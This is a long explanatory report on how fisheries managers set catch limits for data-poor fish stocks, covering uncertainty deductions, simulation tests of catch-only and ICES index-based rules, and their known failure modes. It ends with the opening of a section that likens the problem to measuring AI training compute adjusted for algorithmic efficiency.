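Fishermen who want an assessment may not get one. The council plans three full assessments and two updates for 2027, in a fishery with about 40 managed stocks and groups of stocks. The assessments on its list for 2029 already need more staff time than is available. Where boats don't reach the limit, the deduction doesn't reduce their catch. In 2024 they caught less than a quarter of the legal limit for 19 of 42 stocks and groups.

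Where limits do restrict fishing, the main objection is that the fishery is certain to lose catch for a benefit nobody has measured. A council can't check afterwards whether a deduction prevented overfishing of an unassessed stock, because the true limit remains unknown. Complaints about lost catch have grown since the larger sigmas took effect in 2021. By 2025 the legal limit had fallen by 58 percent for canary rockfish and 68 percent for shortspine thornyhead. Industry advisers called such reductions drastic and out of line with conditions on the water (Pacific Fishery Management Council, *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Harvest Specifications Flexibility*, 2025).

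The advisers blamed the assessments, and the calculations mostly support them. At a P* of 0.45, replacing the old sigmas with the new ones lowers the acceptable catch by at most 6 percent for a category 1 stock with a ten-year-old assessment, and by 11 percent for a category 2 stock. For shortspine thornyhead, the new assessment reduced the deduction but reduced the overfishing limit by far more. The objection is stronger for category 3 stocks, where the deduction is larger and the sigma used to calculate it is a guess.

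### Who decides, and what happens without a sigma

In principle, the scientific committee sets sigma by judging the evidence, and the council chooses P* by deciding how much risk to accept for the extra catch.

But the formula uses only the product of z and sigma, so raising sigma can cut the limit as much as lowering P* does. The invented stock gets 388 tonnes with a sigma of 1.0 and a P* of 0.40, and 389 tonnes with a sigma of 2.0 and a P* of 0.45. Someone who sees only the final limit can't tell whether the scientists were very unsure or the council was careful. Setting sigma at four times the category 1 value, instead of three or six, is also partly a decision about caution, although it is presented as a scientific number. The staff who examined a higher cap on P* wrote that the scientific committee would have to confirm that sigma need not change in response. If scientists did raise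 sigma because the council had accepted more risk, they would be overruling a policy choice.

Even the category 1 value measures how much assessments differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. If they all share a mistake, such as too high a natural mortality, they will produce similar results and sigma will be too small. If the estimates are typically 30 percent too high, then with a sigma of 0.5 and a nominal P* of 0.45, the real chance of overfishing is about 66 percent.

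When scientists can't estimate sigma, they can borrow a value, as the Pacific council does for category 3, or deduct a fixed percentage instead of using the formula. The Pacific plan also permits fixed deductions of 25 percent for category 2 and 50 percent for category 3, though the council had not used them by 2019. The Mid-Atlantic council's fallback is to fish at 75 percent of FMSY. New England, which has no tiers, has a similar default, and its groundfish technical team was using it to prepare white hake limits in January 2026 (Groundfish PDT 2026).

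For the ten-year catch series used earlier, the Gulf of Mexico rule for stocks whose catches seem safe sets the overfishing limit at 806 tonnes and the default acceptable catch one standard deviation lower, at 613 tonnes. The Gulf Council inventory puts the risk of exceeding the overfishing limit at 16 percent. This is the chance that a catch would exceed 806 tonnes if catches varied around 613 tonnes as much as they did in the past. The percentage looks like a P* but means something different, because the calculation ignores how far 806 tonnes might be from the true overfishing limit.

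A fixed percentage is at least plainly a convention, but it still implies some level of risk. If errors in the estimate are lognormal and average zero on the log scale, a 25 percent deduction corresponds to a P* of 0.28 when sigma is 0.5, 0.39 when it is 1.0 and 0.44 when it is 2.0. A 50 percent deduction corresponds to 0.08, 0.24 and 0.36 for the same sigmas. The same deduction therefore protects a well-studied stock strongly and a poorly known one very little, and without a sigma the council cannot know what risk it has accepted.

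## Do catch-only rules prevent overfishing when they are tested?

Scientists can't properly test a catch rule on a real unassessed stock because the true overfishing limit is unknown, and an experiment would take decades and might destroy the stock. They test the rules on simulated stocks instead. In these tests, limits copied from recent catches usually failed to stop overfishing of depleted stocks, while DCAC and DB-SRA did well only when the stock was close to the size the user had assumed.

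### How a simulation test works

Fisheries scientists call the procedure management strategy evaluation. *Evaluation of Acceptable Biological Catch Harvest Control Rules* (Wilberg, Wiedenmann and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a closed loop. A computer model simulates a stock whose size and productivity the researchers know exactly, then produces the data managers would see, such as catch records, with realistic errors. The rule turns these data into a catch limit, the model removes that catch from the stock, and the remaining fish grow, breed and die until the next limit is set. Researchers repeat the run a thousand times or more because a few good or bad breeding years can change the outcome.

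Suppose the invented stock from the earlier sections stands at 2,500 tonnes, half of BMSY, and boats have been landing 450 tonnes a year. The rule sets the limit at the median catch of the last three years, which is 450 tonnes. The stock produces a surplus of 375 tonnes, so it ends the year at 2,425. The limit stays at 450 tonnes, but the shrinking stock produces less each year. By the eleventh year the stock is down to about 1,230 tonnes, and the limit is 37 percent of the stock, up from 18 percent in the first year. In the fourteenth year the limit is larger than the stock.

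The loop shows consequences that a one-time comparison with a stock assessment misses. Carruthers and colleagues point out that a large error in one year's limit may do little harm, but a small error that persists may do a lot.

### The 2014 test

Carruthers and colleagues simulated six kinds of fish: mackerel, butterfish, snapper, porgy, sole and rockfish. Each simulated stock first went through 50 years of fishing. Fishing effort always trended upward for the first 25 years, and after that its trend ranged from a steep fall to a steep rise. By the end, stocks of most kinds averaged about 45 percent of their unfished biomass, though individual stocks varied widely.

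The researchers then applied 25 methods to the same simulated histories. Nine were methods that US managers were using, 12 were alternatives from the scientific literature, and four were reference cases. Two reference cases used a fairly simple stock assessment, one held catch at its latest level, and one held fishing effort at its latest level. Each method set a new limit every three years for 30 years, or 50 years for the slow-growing rockfish. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each method and kind of fish, or 1.5 million in total.

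The researchers also gave the methods wrong information. In each run, for example, the assumed natural mortality differed from the true value by a random factor that stayed the same throughout the run. Estimates of current biomass had both a lasting bias and errors that changed from year to year.

The table shows the percentage of years in which fishing exceeded FMSY, grouped by the size of the stock when the rule took effect. Each range covers five kinds of fish and excludes butterfish. The last column gives the catch in the final five years for stocks that started below half of BMSY, as a percentage of what the best constant fishing rate would have produced.

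| Rule | Start below half of BMSY | Start between half of BMSY and BMSY | Start between BMSY and 1.5 times BMSY | Final yield, start below half of BMSY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median catch, last 3 years | 74–90 | 53–74 | 26–43 | 9–23 |
| Median catch, last 10 years | 85–95 | 61–83 | 22–47 | 5–17 |
| Third-highest catch, last 10 years | 91–97 | 76–90 | 41–62 | 2–9 |
| Latest catch held constant | 74–90 | 53–74 | 26–43 | 9–23 |
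| Latest effort held constant | 91–95 | 67–78 | 21–34 | 25–38 |
| DCAC, assumed depletion | 24–69 | 0–9 | 0 | 22–28 |
| DB-SRA, assumed depletion | 26–74 | 1–16 | 0–2 | 20–25 |
| DB-SRA, updated depletion | 5–21 | 8–29 | 9–33 | 48–77 |

The rules based on recent catches did worst for depleted stocks. Setting the limit at the third-highest catch, as the South Atlantic council had done for some stocks, drove 19 of every 20 stocks that started below half of BMSY to less than a tenth of BMSY. Even among stocks that started between half of BMSY and BMSY, seven in ten ended that low.

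Butterfish responded differently because they are short-lived and their breeding success varies greatly. Their numbers can double or halve even without fishing, so many depleted stocks recovered under rules that ruined stocks of the other species. The three-year median rule led to overfishing of depleted butterfish in 31 percent of years.

### Why the errors don't correct themselves

For the other five kinds of fish, the three-year median led to exactly as much overfishing as holding the latest catch constant, because once boats have taken the full limit for three years, the median of those catches equals the limit. The rule then sets the same limit again, without any new information about the fish.

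Carruthers and colleagues identify this lack of feedback as the main reason for the poor results. If the limit starts too high, the stock shrinks and the same catch removes a growing share of it, but the next limit does not change in response. A limit that starts too low isn't corrected either, so the stock grows and the fishery loses catch. With a limit of 300 tonnes, the invented stock would grow from 5,000 to about 8,160 tonnes, and boats would catch 200 tonnes a year less than they could at BMSY.

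Constant effort provides some feedback, because boats working the same number of days catch fewer fish as the stock shrinks. If boats take 18 percent of the invented stock each year instead of 450 tonnes, the stock declines towards 1,000 tonnes but doesn't disappear. Fishing still exceeds FMSY every year, but the percentage of years with overfishing doesn't measure how severe it was. This explains how constant effort could cause overfishing in more than 90 percent of years for depleted stocks and still leave a larger final yield than any of the recent-catch rules.

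The three recent-catch rules in the test made no reduction for uncertainty, so they did not directly test the 1998 scalars. In the example, reducing the limit once to 75 percent would lower it from 450 to about 338 tonnes. This is less than the stock's surplus, so the stock would begin to recover. If past catches had been higher, the limit would need a larger reduction.

The test included something close to the ORCS approach. The researchers had no defensible way to simulate experts' scores, so they used an error-prone estimate of the stock's size instead, then applied the ORCS scalars to average catch. For depleted stocks, this led to overfishing in 52 to 73 percent of years, which is better than the recent-catch rules. Halving the catch was often too small a cut, or came too late. Real scoring might do worse, since the original ORCS scores put nearly every stock in the middle category,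 where the limit is average catch.

### DCAC and DB-SRA with assumed depletion

The Pacific council's versions of DCAC and DB-SRA assumed that about 40 percent of unfished biomass remained, whatever had happened to the stock. Carruthers and colleagues tested them using the council's reductions, which set the catch limit at 91.3, 83.4 or 69.4 percent of the calculated value. The table above uses 69.4 percent. When stocks started between half of BMSY and BMSY, the assumption was roughly right and overfishing was uncommon. When they started lower, DCAC led to overfishing of mackerel in 69 percent of years and of snapper in 24 percent.

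For rockfish, which grow slowly, DCAC almost never led to overfishing when the stock started between half of BMSY and BMSY, but the final catch was only 22 percent of what the best constant fishing rate would have produced. With the smallest reduction, the catch rose to 29 percent. A fishing community might not regard a rule that always yields so little as a success, even though it is safe.

The size of the reduction mattered much less than the assumption about depletion. For depleted mackerel, DB-SRA led to overfishing in 83 percent of years with the smallest reduction and 74 percent with the largest. A council's assumption that the stock is near its target size therefore matters more than which P* it accepts.

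The researchers also tested versions that received a new, error-prone estimate of depletion at each update. DB-SRA, which accounts for the stock's current size, performed much better for depleted stocks, but DCAC did not. For healthy stocks, updating DB-SRA did some harm. If the estimate overstated how many fish remained, the limit could be far above MSY.

A lasting bias in these estimates did much more damage than random errors, because limits that are too high in some years and too low in others partly balance out, while an estimate that is always twice the true value makes the limit too high every time. But Carruthers and colleagues concede that a stock with regular estimates of biomass or depletion would not normally count as data-poor, so the best results depended on information that managers with only a catch record don't have.

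The test also casts doubt on whether P* matches the actual risk of overfishing. Some versions used the 25th or 50th percentile of the calculated limits, which is supposed to give a 25 or 50 percent chance of overfishing. For depleted stocks, the 25th percentile from DCAC led to overfishing in 41 to 78 percent of years, while the 50th percentile from DB-SRA led to it in only 9 to 29 percent. These rates differed from the nominal risks because the calculated spread did not include all the ways in which the method could be wrong.

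### Limiting catch or limiting effort

Managers can also use a catch-only model to limit how much boats fish instead of how much they catch. Walsh, Minto and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches in *Trade-offs for data-limited fisheries when using harvest strategies based on catch-only models*. They estimated each stock's size relative to BMSY with a superensemble of three catch-only methods, including a version of Catch-MSY, then applied control rules that set either a catch limit or an effort limit.

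The simulated stocks resembled bocaccio rockfish, Pacific sardine, petrale sole, corvina reina (a tropical croaker) and skipjack tuna. The researchers simulated 60 years of fishing before management began. In one scenario the fishing rate rose steadily, and in the other effort followed the abundance of fish, as it might in a fishery open to everyone. They then projected each rule's results over 5 and 20 years and compared them with business as usual.

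The rules generally reduced overfishing and left more stocks above BMSY than business as usual did, though yields were often poor. Cautious limits on fishing effort were robust to errors in the catch-only estimates. Catch limits based on the same estimates had a high probability of overfishing and left more stocks overfished. The superensemble tended to overestimate how many fish remained, which is much more dangerous under a catch limit than under an effort limit.

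Suppose the invented stock is really 2,500 tonnes but the model estimates 5,000. A catch limit at FMSY would be a tenth of the estimate, or 500 tonnes. That is 20 percent of the actual stock and more than its surplus of 375 tonnes. If managers instead allow the number of fishing days that normally removes a tenth of the stock, boats catch 250 tonnes and the stock recovers despite the wrong estimate.

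To set an effort limit, managers need to know what share of the stock a day's fishing removes, and that share rises as boats and gear improve. If boats become 3 percent more efficient each year, the same number of days removes about a third more of the stock after ten years. Carruthers and colleagues found that, under rules that do not respond to the stock's condition, the two strongest influences on overfishing were rising fishing efficiency and the stock's ability to keep producing young when few adults remain. Managers therefore have to keep adjusting the limit for efficiency, or it will gradually become looser.

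### When managers misjudge the stock

In a 2013 paper, John Wiedenmann, Michael Wilberg and Thomas Miller tested how catch rules for data-poor stocks perform when assumptions about the stock are wrong. They simulated slow-, medium- and fast-growing fish, each with a history of light, full or excessive fishing. They used unbiased information in one set of runs and greatly inflated estimates of biomass in another.

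No rule did well in every case. Rules that performed well with unbiased information tended to perform poorly with inflated estimates, and vice versa. Only the most conservative rules limited overfishing in most cases, and they allowed very small catches when the information was sound. Walsh and colleagues similarly describe ORCS and the 1998 scalars as conservative, but say they often led to overfishing when a stock was placed in too favourable a category.

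Reviewers had already criticized the team's 2011 report to the Mid-Atlantic council on the same question. *Peer Review of Wilberg et al* (Vaughan 2012) collects the objections of three reviewers. Christopher Legault, a government fisheries scientist, argued that the report did not weigh overfishing against lost catch. He observed that if preventing overfishing is the only aim, a catch of zero is always the best choice. For heavily fished, slow-growing stocks, the 1998 scalars were the only rule that kept the probability of overfishing below 50 percent, but average catches under them were typically about a third of those under other rules.

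James Berkson, who had led the group that designed ORCS, thought the simulated managers were implausibly slow to correct their mistakes. They could overestimate the stock every four years for 20 years, and a fleet could catch 95 percent of the available fish for several years in a row before anyone recalculated the limit. He also complained that the report ignored the flexibility of ORCS. He had an interest in that method's reputation, but his criticism of the simulated managers applies to most simulations of this kind.

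Evidence from real stocks supports the main finding about past catches. *Evaluating the performance of data-limited methods for setting catch targets* (2019), a retrospective study led by Wiedenmann, applied simple methods to well-studied stocks off the northeastern United States and compared the resulting targets with the stocks' overfishing limits. Most methods that used average catches, or adjusted recent catches by the trend in an abundance index, gave targets above the limit for stocks with a history of overfishing and unnecessarily low targets for lightly fished stocks.

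Only catch curves, which estimate the death rate from how quickly fish become scarcer with age in the catch, avoided this pattern. They mostly came close to the overfishing limit, even for stocks that had been heavily fished. But they require the ages of caught fish, and they sometimes gave unsustainable targets, particularly for stocks that breed well only in occasional years. The study took its overfishing limits from stock assessments, so it could not reveal errors in those assessments.

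### When a full assessment fails

Managers may need a simple rule to set the catch limit even for a well-studied stock, because reviewers occasionally reject an assessment. A common reason is a retrospective pattern, in which each new assessment shows that the previous ones overestimated the stock. In *Data Rich but Model Resistant*, Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues asked whether managers would do better to switch to a simple method or to keep the flawed assessment and correct it.

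They simulated 50 years of fishing for a typical groundfish of the northeastern United States, followed by 40 years in which managers set catch limits every two years. They compared 12 simple methods, a combination of several of them, and the corrected assessment, running each one 1,000 times in each of 16 scenarios. The scenarios varied the fishing history, the ages of fish that boats caught, the reduction for uncertainty, and whether the assessment's error came from a large unreported catch or from a rise in natural mortality that scientists had not noticed.

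If past assessments have typically overestimated the stock by half, scientists correct the latest estimate by dividing it by 1.5, so 6,000 tonnes becomes 4,000. On average, using the corrected assessment kept the stock above BMSY and limited overfishing. Five of the simple methods performed poorly overall, with frequent overfishing and small stocks, and cutting their catch limits by 25 percent was not enough to prevent this. The best simple methods included some that adjusted recent catch by a survey trend, but even these failed when the stock was depleted and much of the catch was unreported.

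In the worst scenarios, managers saw only a fifth of the true catch, so boats could take 5,000 tonnes under a 1,000-tonne limit and still appear to comply. The corrected assessment was vulnerable too, especially when the stock started in fairly good condition. *Performance review of simple management procedures* (2016), a later test led by Carruthers, also found that simple rules were most sensitive to bias in catch data.

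The comparison somewhat favoured the assessment, because Legault and colleagues gave it the correct values for many quantities that scientists must estimate in practice. They also left out rules based only on catch, partly because these had performed poorly in earlier tests. The study therefore doesn't show how catch-only rules compare with a flawed assessment, but it gives reason to doubt that a simple method will avoid the problem that affected the complicated one.

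A full assessment does not always prevent more overfishing than DCAC. In the 2014 test, the reference assessment with a 25 percent reduction led to overfishing in 9 to 44 percent of years for stocks that started between half of BMSY and BMSY, compared with 0 to 9 percent for DCAC. The assessment assumed that fishing mortality rose in proportion to effort, although the simulated boats could become more efficient. For stocks that started below half of BMSY, the assessment did better, with overfishing in 3 to 28 percent of years compared with 24 to 69 percent for DCAC.

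### What the simulations leave out

Carruthers and colleagues assumed that boats always caught exactly the limit. Many real fleets catch much less because they lack buyers or catch the species only by accident, and in those cases a limit that is too high does little harm. Other fleets exceed the limit or fail to report what they catch. The researchers expected these differences to affect all the methods about equally. That is doubtful, because a rule based on past catches carries any shortfall into the next limit, as in the ratchet effect, while a rule based on an abundance estimate does not.

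The simulated managers also kept applying the same rule while the stock collapsed. Real managers may notice that fish are getting smaller, that boats catch less per trip or that a fleet takes longer to fill its quota. In the 2012 review, Legault suggested using such signs to check whether a data-poor rule was working. This works only if someone monitors the signs, which is least likely for a low-priced species that few people study.

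A poor result in a simulation doesn't always predict a poor result at sea. Managers in the northeastern United States set skate catches with one of the methods that failed in the study of rejected assessments. Legault and colleagues report that six of the seven skate species there are considered to be in good condition, and they suspect that the outcome depends partly on a stock's condition when managers first adopt the method. The stocks might have done as well under another method, so their condition doesn't prove that this one works.

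The tests are also weaker evidence than they seem on whether a bad limit is worse than none. Carruthers and colleagues concluded that average-catch rules were no better than the status quo, by which they meant holding catch or effort at its current level. Holding catch constant is itself a catch limit, and holding effort constant prevents the growth possible in an unregulated fishery, where more boats can join and each can fish harder.

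Suppose the invented stock is at 8,000 tonnes, boats catch 300 tonnes a year, and the fishery is growing. If effort rises by 10 percent a year without a limit, the fishing rate passes FMSY in the twelfth year. Limiting the catch to its three-year median would keep it at about 300 tonnes, which the stock can sustain indefinitely. For the stock that started at 2,500 tonnes with catches of 450, the same rule leads to collapse, because the rule cannot detect that the stock is depleted and that catches need to be cut.

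## What does one measured signal of abundance add to a catch rule?

Rules that use only past catches fail mainly because they don't respond when the stock changes. A survey lets a rule respond, even if it shows only whether fish are becoming scarcer and not how many there are. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on catches from more than 260 stocks in the Northeast Atlantic, about 60 percent of them data-limited. It has developed and tested several rules that use surveys this way.

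### The six ICES categories

ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) sorts stocks by the information available about them. Stocks in category 3 have an abundance index, such as the kilograms of fish a survey ship catches per hour.

| Category | Information | Usual basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full stock assessment | Forecast from the assessment |
| 2 | Simpler model, or an assessment that scientists trust only for trends | Cautious forecast from the model |
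| 3 | Abundance index, often with the lengths of fish in the catch | The rfb, chr or rb rule |
| 4 | Mainly Norway lobster stocks whose abundance scientists can infer | Cautious harvest rate |
| 5 | Landings only, or a short series of catches | Previous advice, with periodic cuts |
| 6 | Negligible landings, or fish caught mostly by accident | Previous advice, with periodic cuts |

For a category 3 stock, scientists first try to fit a simple population model. If the model is acceptable, the stock moves to category 2. Otherwise, they use one of the three rules below.

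### Advice from landings alone

For categories 5 and 6, ICES repeats its previous advice and cuts it by 20 percent every three years. Advice of 400 tonnes would fall to 320, then 256, then 205. In practice, ICES doesn't make the cut on schedule for every stock. This rule was still the default when Amaro, Andrade Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) reported on WKLIFE XIV, the latest annual meeting about data-limited stocks, in *Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history traits*. They expected no replacement in time for the 2026 advice, but thought one might be ready for 2027.

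The cuts come on a fixed schedule, whatever the condition of the stock. Suppose boats have been taking 450 tonnes a year from the invented stock of the earlier sections. If the stock stands at 2,500 tonnes, the first cut, to 360 tonnes, brings the catch just below the yearly surplus of 375, and the stock starts to recover. If it stands at 1,500 tonnes, the surplus is only 255, and the stock runs out in the fifteenth year despite five cuts. If it is large and lightly fished, the cuts reduce the catch needlessly, and the advised catch can never rise again.

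### The rfb rule

The main rule for category 3 multiplies the previous advice by four factors:

new advice = previous advice × r × f × b × m.

In *cat3advice*, a guide to software that applies the 2025 ICES guidelines, Fischer (2025) works through the rule for plaice in the western English Channel. The previous advice, for 2022, was 1,742 tonnes.

| Factor | Definition | Plaice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
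| r | Mean index of the last two years, divided by the mean of the three years before | 0.81 / 1.10 kg per hour | 0.739 |
| f | Mean length of fish in the catch, divided by a reference length | 319 / 344 mm | 0.927 |
| b | Latest index divided by a trigger level, but never more than 1 | 1.03 is above the trigger of 0.39 | 1 |
| m | Precautionary multiplier, which depends on how fast the species grows | Value for slow growth | 0.95 |

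The product is 1,742 × 0.739 × 0.927 × 1 × 0.95 = 1,134 tonnes. The final advice for 2023 and 2024 was slightly higher, at 1,219 tonnes, because the rule lets the advice rise by at most 20 percent or fall by at most 30 percent unless b is below 1.

The trend (r) cannot show whether a stock is too small. If the invented stock is at 2,000 tonnes and boats take its whole surplus of 320 tonnes every year, the index stays flat and r stays at 1. A rule that used only r would keep the stock at a fifth of its unfished size indefinitely.

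The length factor (f) addresses this problem. Heavy fishing removes fish before they can grow large, so the average fish in the catch becomes shorter. The reference length is the average that scientists would expect if the fishing rate equalled natural mortality:

reference length = 0.75 × length at first capture + 0.25 × final length.

The length at first capture is roughly the size at which the gear starts to catch the fish in large numbers, and the final length is the size that old fish approach. For plaice, these are 264 and 585 mm, which gives a reference length of 344 mm. The formula assumes that FMSY equals natural mortality, which MacCall considered out of date. With his ratio of FMSY to natural mortality, 0.8, the reference length would be 351 mm, so the assumption causes only a small error.

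The safeguard (b) cuts the advised catch further when the index falls below 1.4 times its lowest value on record. Scientists calculate this trigger and the reference length once, in the first year, and then keep them fixed, because recalculating them as a stock declined would lower the standards used to judge it.

The previous advice can be a poor starting point if boats catch far more or far less than ICES advised. In that case the guidelines allow scientists to start from recent average catch, as ICES (2026) did in advice for blue ling around the Faroe Islands. Starting from recent catch partly brings back the ratchet effect.

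Advice of zero causes a different problem, because the rule multiplies earlier advice and so can never raise it above zero. When ICES first applied the rule to starry ray in the North Sea and nearby waters, in 2023, the earlier advice was zero, although boats were catching several hundred tonnes a year and discarding most of them. ICES's *Twelfth Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history* (2023) tested restarting the rule from half the average catch in years when the fish were long enough. This hardly changed the risk to the simulated stocks. For starry ray, though, the zero was intentional, because the EU and the UK prohibit landing the species.

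### The rb and chr rules

If scientists have no reliable length data, they can drop f and use the rb rule:

new advice = previous advice × r × b × m, with m = 0.5.

For plaice, this gives 643 tonnes before the limit on changes. ICES calls the rb rule a method of last resort.

The chr rule, short for constant harvest rate, does not start from the previous advice:

new advice = latest index × target harvest rate × b × m, with m = 0.5.

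The harvest rate here is the catch divided by the index, so scientists can calculate it without knowing the size of the stock. To set the target, they average the harvest rates from the years in which the average fish in the catch was at least as long as the reference length. After that, the rule requires no more length data.

The plaice data also show how this can fail, because the average length was below 344 mm in all eight years on record and no year could be used to set a target. To demonstrate the calculation, Fischer instead uses a made-up reference length of 330 mm. Two years then qualify, the target is 2,212 tonnes per unit of the index, and the rule gives 1.03 × 2,212 × 0.5, or about 1,138 tonnes.

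The choice of rule depends on the data and on the growth coefficient k, which measures how quickly fish approach their final length. A fish takes about seven years to complete half of its remaining growth at a k of 0.1, and a year and a half at 0.45.

| Rule | Stocks | Multiplier | New advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| rfb | k below 0.2 | 0.95 | Every two years |
| rfb | k from 0.2 to just under 0.32 | 0.90 | Every two years |
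| chr | k from 0.32 to just under 0.45 | 0.5 | Every year |
| rb | No reliable length data, and not short-lived | 0.5 | Every two years |

Faster-growing species need other methods. One compares the latest index with the average of the previous two years, so it responds sooner than r does.

### Why less information brings a harsher multiplier

The rb rule has no target. Under the rfb rule, lower catches let the fish grow longer, which raises f until it cancels the multiplier m. Setting m to 0.95 therefore has the same effect as raising the reference length, which for plaice would go from 344 mm to 362 mm. Once the average fish reaches that length and the index is steady, the advised catch stops falling.

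Under the rb rule, only growth in the index can offset the multiplier, and the index would have to double between the two periods to keep the advice unchanged. If the index stayed flat, the advice for plaice would fall by 30 percent at every update, from 1,742 tonnes to about 290 after ten years.

The 0.5 multiplier comes from simulations in ICES's *Tenth Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history* (2020). For the median stock, a multiplier of about 0.9 kept the risk of severe depletion within the permitted 5 percent. But results varied widely, and some stocks exceeded 5 percent at any multiplier, so the scientists settled on 0.5 as a compromise. In 2023 they considered raising it to 0.75 for slow-growing species but could not agree. They preferred to avoid the rb rule altogether, since a single year of length data may be enough to use one of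 the other two rules.

The fishing industry has objected to multipliers this low. According to ICES, the Scottish Fishermen's Federation pointed to whiting between Denmark and Sweden, where the advised catch fell by 27 percent although the estimated stock had grown by 45 percent. A multiplier of 0.5 produces that cut, since 1.45 × 0.5 is 0.725. The federation also argued that even the rfb rule's multiplier of 0.95 keeps reducing the advised catch when nothing changes. This is true only until the fish in the catch get longer, which may never happen in a fishery where buyers want small fish.

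The chr rule also uses 0.5, but only to halve the target rate once. If the target equals FMSY and the index is accurate, the invented stock settles at 7,500 tonnes and yields 375 tonnes a year, three quarters of MSY. Unlike a fixed catch of 375 tonnes, this catch falls with the stock, so a depleted stock can recover.

### Results of the simulation tests

ICES considers a rule precautionary if the spawning stock has no more than a 5 percent chance of falling below a limit at which breeding suffers. In the simulations, this limit was the size at which the stock produces 30 percent fewer young than it would unfished. The 2020 tests covered 29 stocks, with growth rates (k) from 0.08 for an anglerfish to 1 for sandeel. Some runs began with overfished stocks, others with stocks in a wide range of conditions. The tests ran each rule for 100 years, 500 times per case, with random errors of about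 20 percent in the index and the mean length.

For stocks with k below 0.2, the median risk under the rfb rule stayed within 5 percent at multipliers up to 0.95. For stocks with k between 0.2 and 0.32, it stayed within 5 percent at multipliers up to 0.8, though the current guidelines allow 0.90. These are medians, so about half of the simulated cases carried a higher risk at the cutoff. For faster-growing species, the rule could meet the 5 percent standard only by allowing very little catch or none.

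A rival rule for sharks and rays left out the safeguard, b, and changed the advice more slowly. For stocks that were overfished at the start, the risk was several times as high under that rule as under the rfb rule.

Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues (2022) tested the chr rule in *Exploring a relative harvest rate strategy for moderately data-limited fisheries management*, using the same 29 stocks over 50 years. They scored each rule on stock size, catch, stability and risk. The chr rule beat the matching version of the rfb rule in every case except sandeel with both rules at their default settings.

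That result seems to favour also using the chr rule for slow-growing species, but the rule depends on setting the right target harvest rate. In runs with a perfect index, long-run catches of anglerfish exceeded 90 percent of MSY only at harvest rates below 0.15, while catches of whiting did so at rates from 0.2 to 0.6. For sandeel, no rate produced 30 percent of MSY. If boats have overfished a stock throughout the years on record, the target will probably be too high.

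Fischer and colleagues judged a multiplier of 0.5 to be precautionary for all stocks with k below 0.45. That looks too optimistic given their results for the slowest-growing anglerfish. With limits on how fast the advice could change, no multiplier brought its risk down to 5 percent when its starting condition varied widely. For slower-growing species in general, 0.5 may also allow less catch than a better-chosen value would.

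Testing a rule on a model of the particular stock can avoid some of this loss. ICES scientists did this for Channel plaice in 2024, using 14 versions of a simulated stock. According to Amaro and colleagues, the chr rule tuned this way gave higher catches than the rfb rule it replaced.

### A proposed rule for stocks without an index

The 2025 workshop also examined a rule that would replace the automatic 20 percent cuts for stocks with catch and length data but no index. If catches rise while the fish don't get shorter, boats are probably catching more because there are more fish. The rule therefore raises the advised catch by 10 percent if either catches or mean length is rising and neither is falling, and cuts it by 20 percent if either is falling. If the mean length is more than 10 percent above or below the reference length, that difference alone determines the change.

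In simulations of the same 29 stocks, the long-run risk was around 5 percent for most stocks that started above half of BMSY, and higher for those that started more depleted. The researchers showed a direct comparison with the current cuts for four species. The new rule reduced the risk sooner and further than the current cuts did for turbot and herring, and by about the same amount for anglerfish and pollack.

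The workshop was reluctant to adopt the rule immediately. When members tried it on real stocks, it would have cut the advised catch for most of the stocks. By default, the rule measures each trend over three years. The slope of a line fitted to three yearly points depends only on the first and last, so one odd year can change the advised catch. Using five years lowered the risk but also the long-run catch.

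The formula can also cut catches repeatedly even if the stock is growing. If boats take everything they are allowed, a 20 percent cut shows up as falling catches at the next update and triggers another cut. The cuts continue until the fish are more than 10 percent longer than the reference length. This is the ratchet effect again, and ending it depends on good length data.

### When the signal is wrong

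The plaice index shows how much noise can matter. It fell to 0.60 in 2020, then rose 72 percent to 1.03 in 2021. If the 2020 figure had also been 1.03, the rfb rule would have given about 1,430 tonnes instead of 1,134. Averaging several years dampens such swings but makes the rule slower to respond. When Fischer and colleagues increased the errors in simulations of pollack, the stock and the catch were both smaller, and the risk rose.

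Delays in the data matter most for species that change quickly. The plaice advice for 2024 used an index covering 2017 to 2021. A long-lived stock changes little in that time, but a short-lived one may have replaced most of its fish. Length data often lag even further behind, because the sizes of fish caught today reflect years of past fishing. In one simulation at the 2025 workshop, a model that used lengths in place of an index matched the stock's true path best when the researchers shifted the length signal by six years.

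Lengths can also change for reasons other than fishing. A good breeding year adds many small fish, which lowers the average length and can reduce the recommended catch just as the stock is growing. The Scottish Fishermen's Federation made this complaint about ling, whose index had more than tripled since 2001 while the catch limit fell to less than half its level in the mid-2000s. *Whiting Merlangius merlangus in Division 3a*, a trial of the rfb rule on the whiting stock mentioned above, found few large fish and could not determine whether boats had caught them or they had moved elsewhere.

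The most dangerous error is an index that stays high while the stock falls, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. It can happen when the index comes from commercial catch rates and the fish gather in schools, because boats keep finding full schools until few are left. An index that is always 30 percent too high does no harm under the chr rule, because the target harvest rate contains the same error, but an error that changes over time does. ICES acknowledged in 2020 that most of its simulations had assumed random, unbiased errors, and listed hyperstability among the problems still to test.

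Suppose the index for the invented stock follows the square root of its biomass, and the chr target is correct at 5,000 tonnes. Without a multiplier, the rule allows a catch of 500 tonnes at that size. When the stock falls to 1,250 tonnes, the index only halves, so the rule allows 250 tonnes, which is more than the surplus of 219 tonnes. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers the catch to 125 tonnes, and the stock can recover. But if the index did not fall at all, the rule would allow a constant 250 tonnes even with the multiplier, and a stock below about 1,460 tonnes would collapse.

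## What is known and what is disputed when AI training compute is adjusted for better algorithms?

Regulators who want to limit AI training have a problem much like that of a fishery manager with only a catch record. They can measure the compute used to train a model, but they care about what the model can do, and better algorithms keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

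Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The efficiency multiplier is how many times less training compute a developer needs than in a base year to reach the same capability. Together they give effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier.

Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, the base year, and developers could match it with 10^24 FLOP in 2026. The multiplier for 2026 is then 10, so a run of 10^25 FLOP that year has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. It should produce a model about as capable as one that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023.

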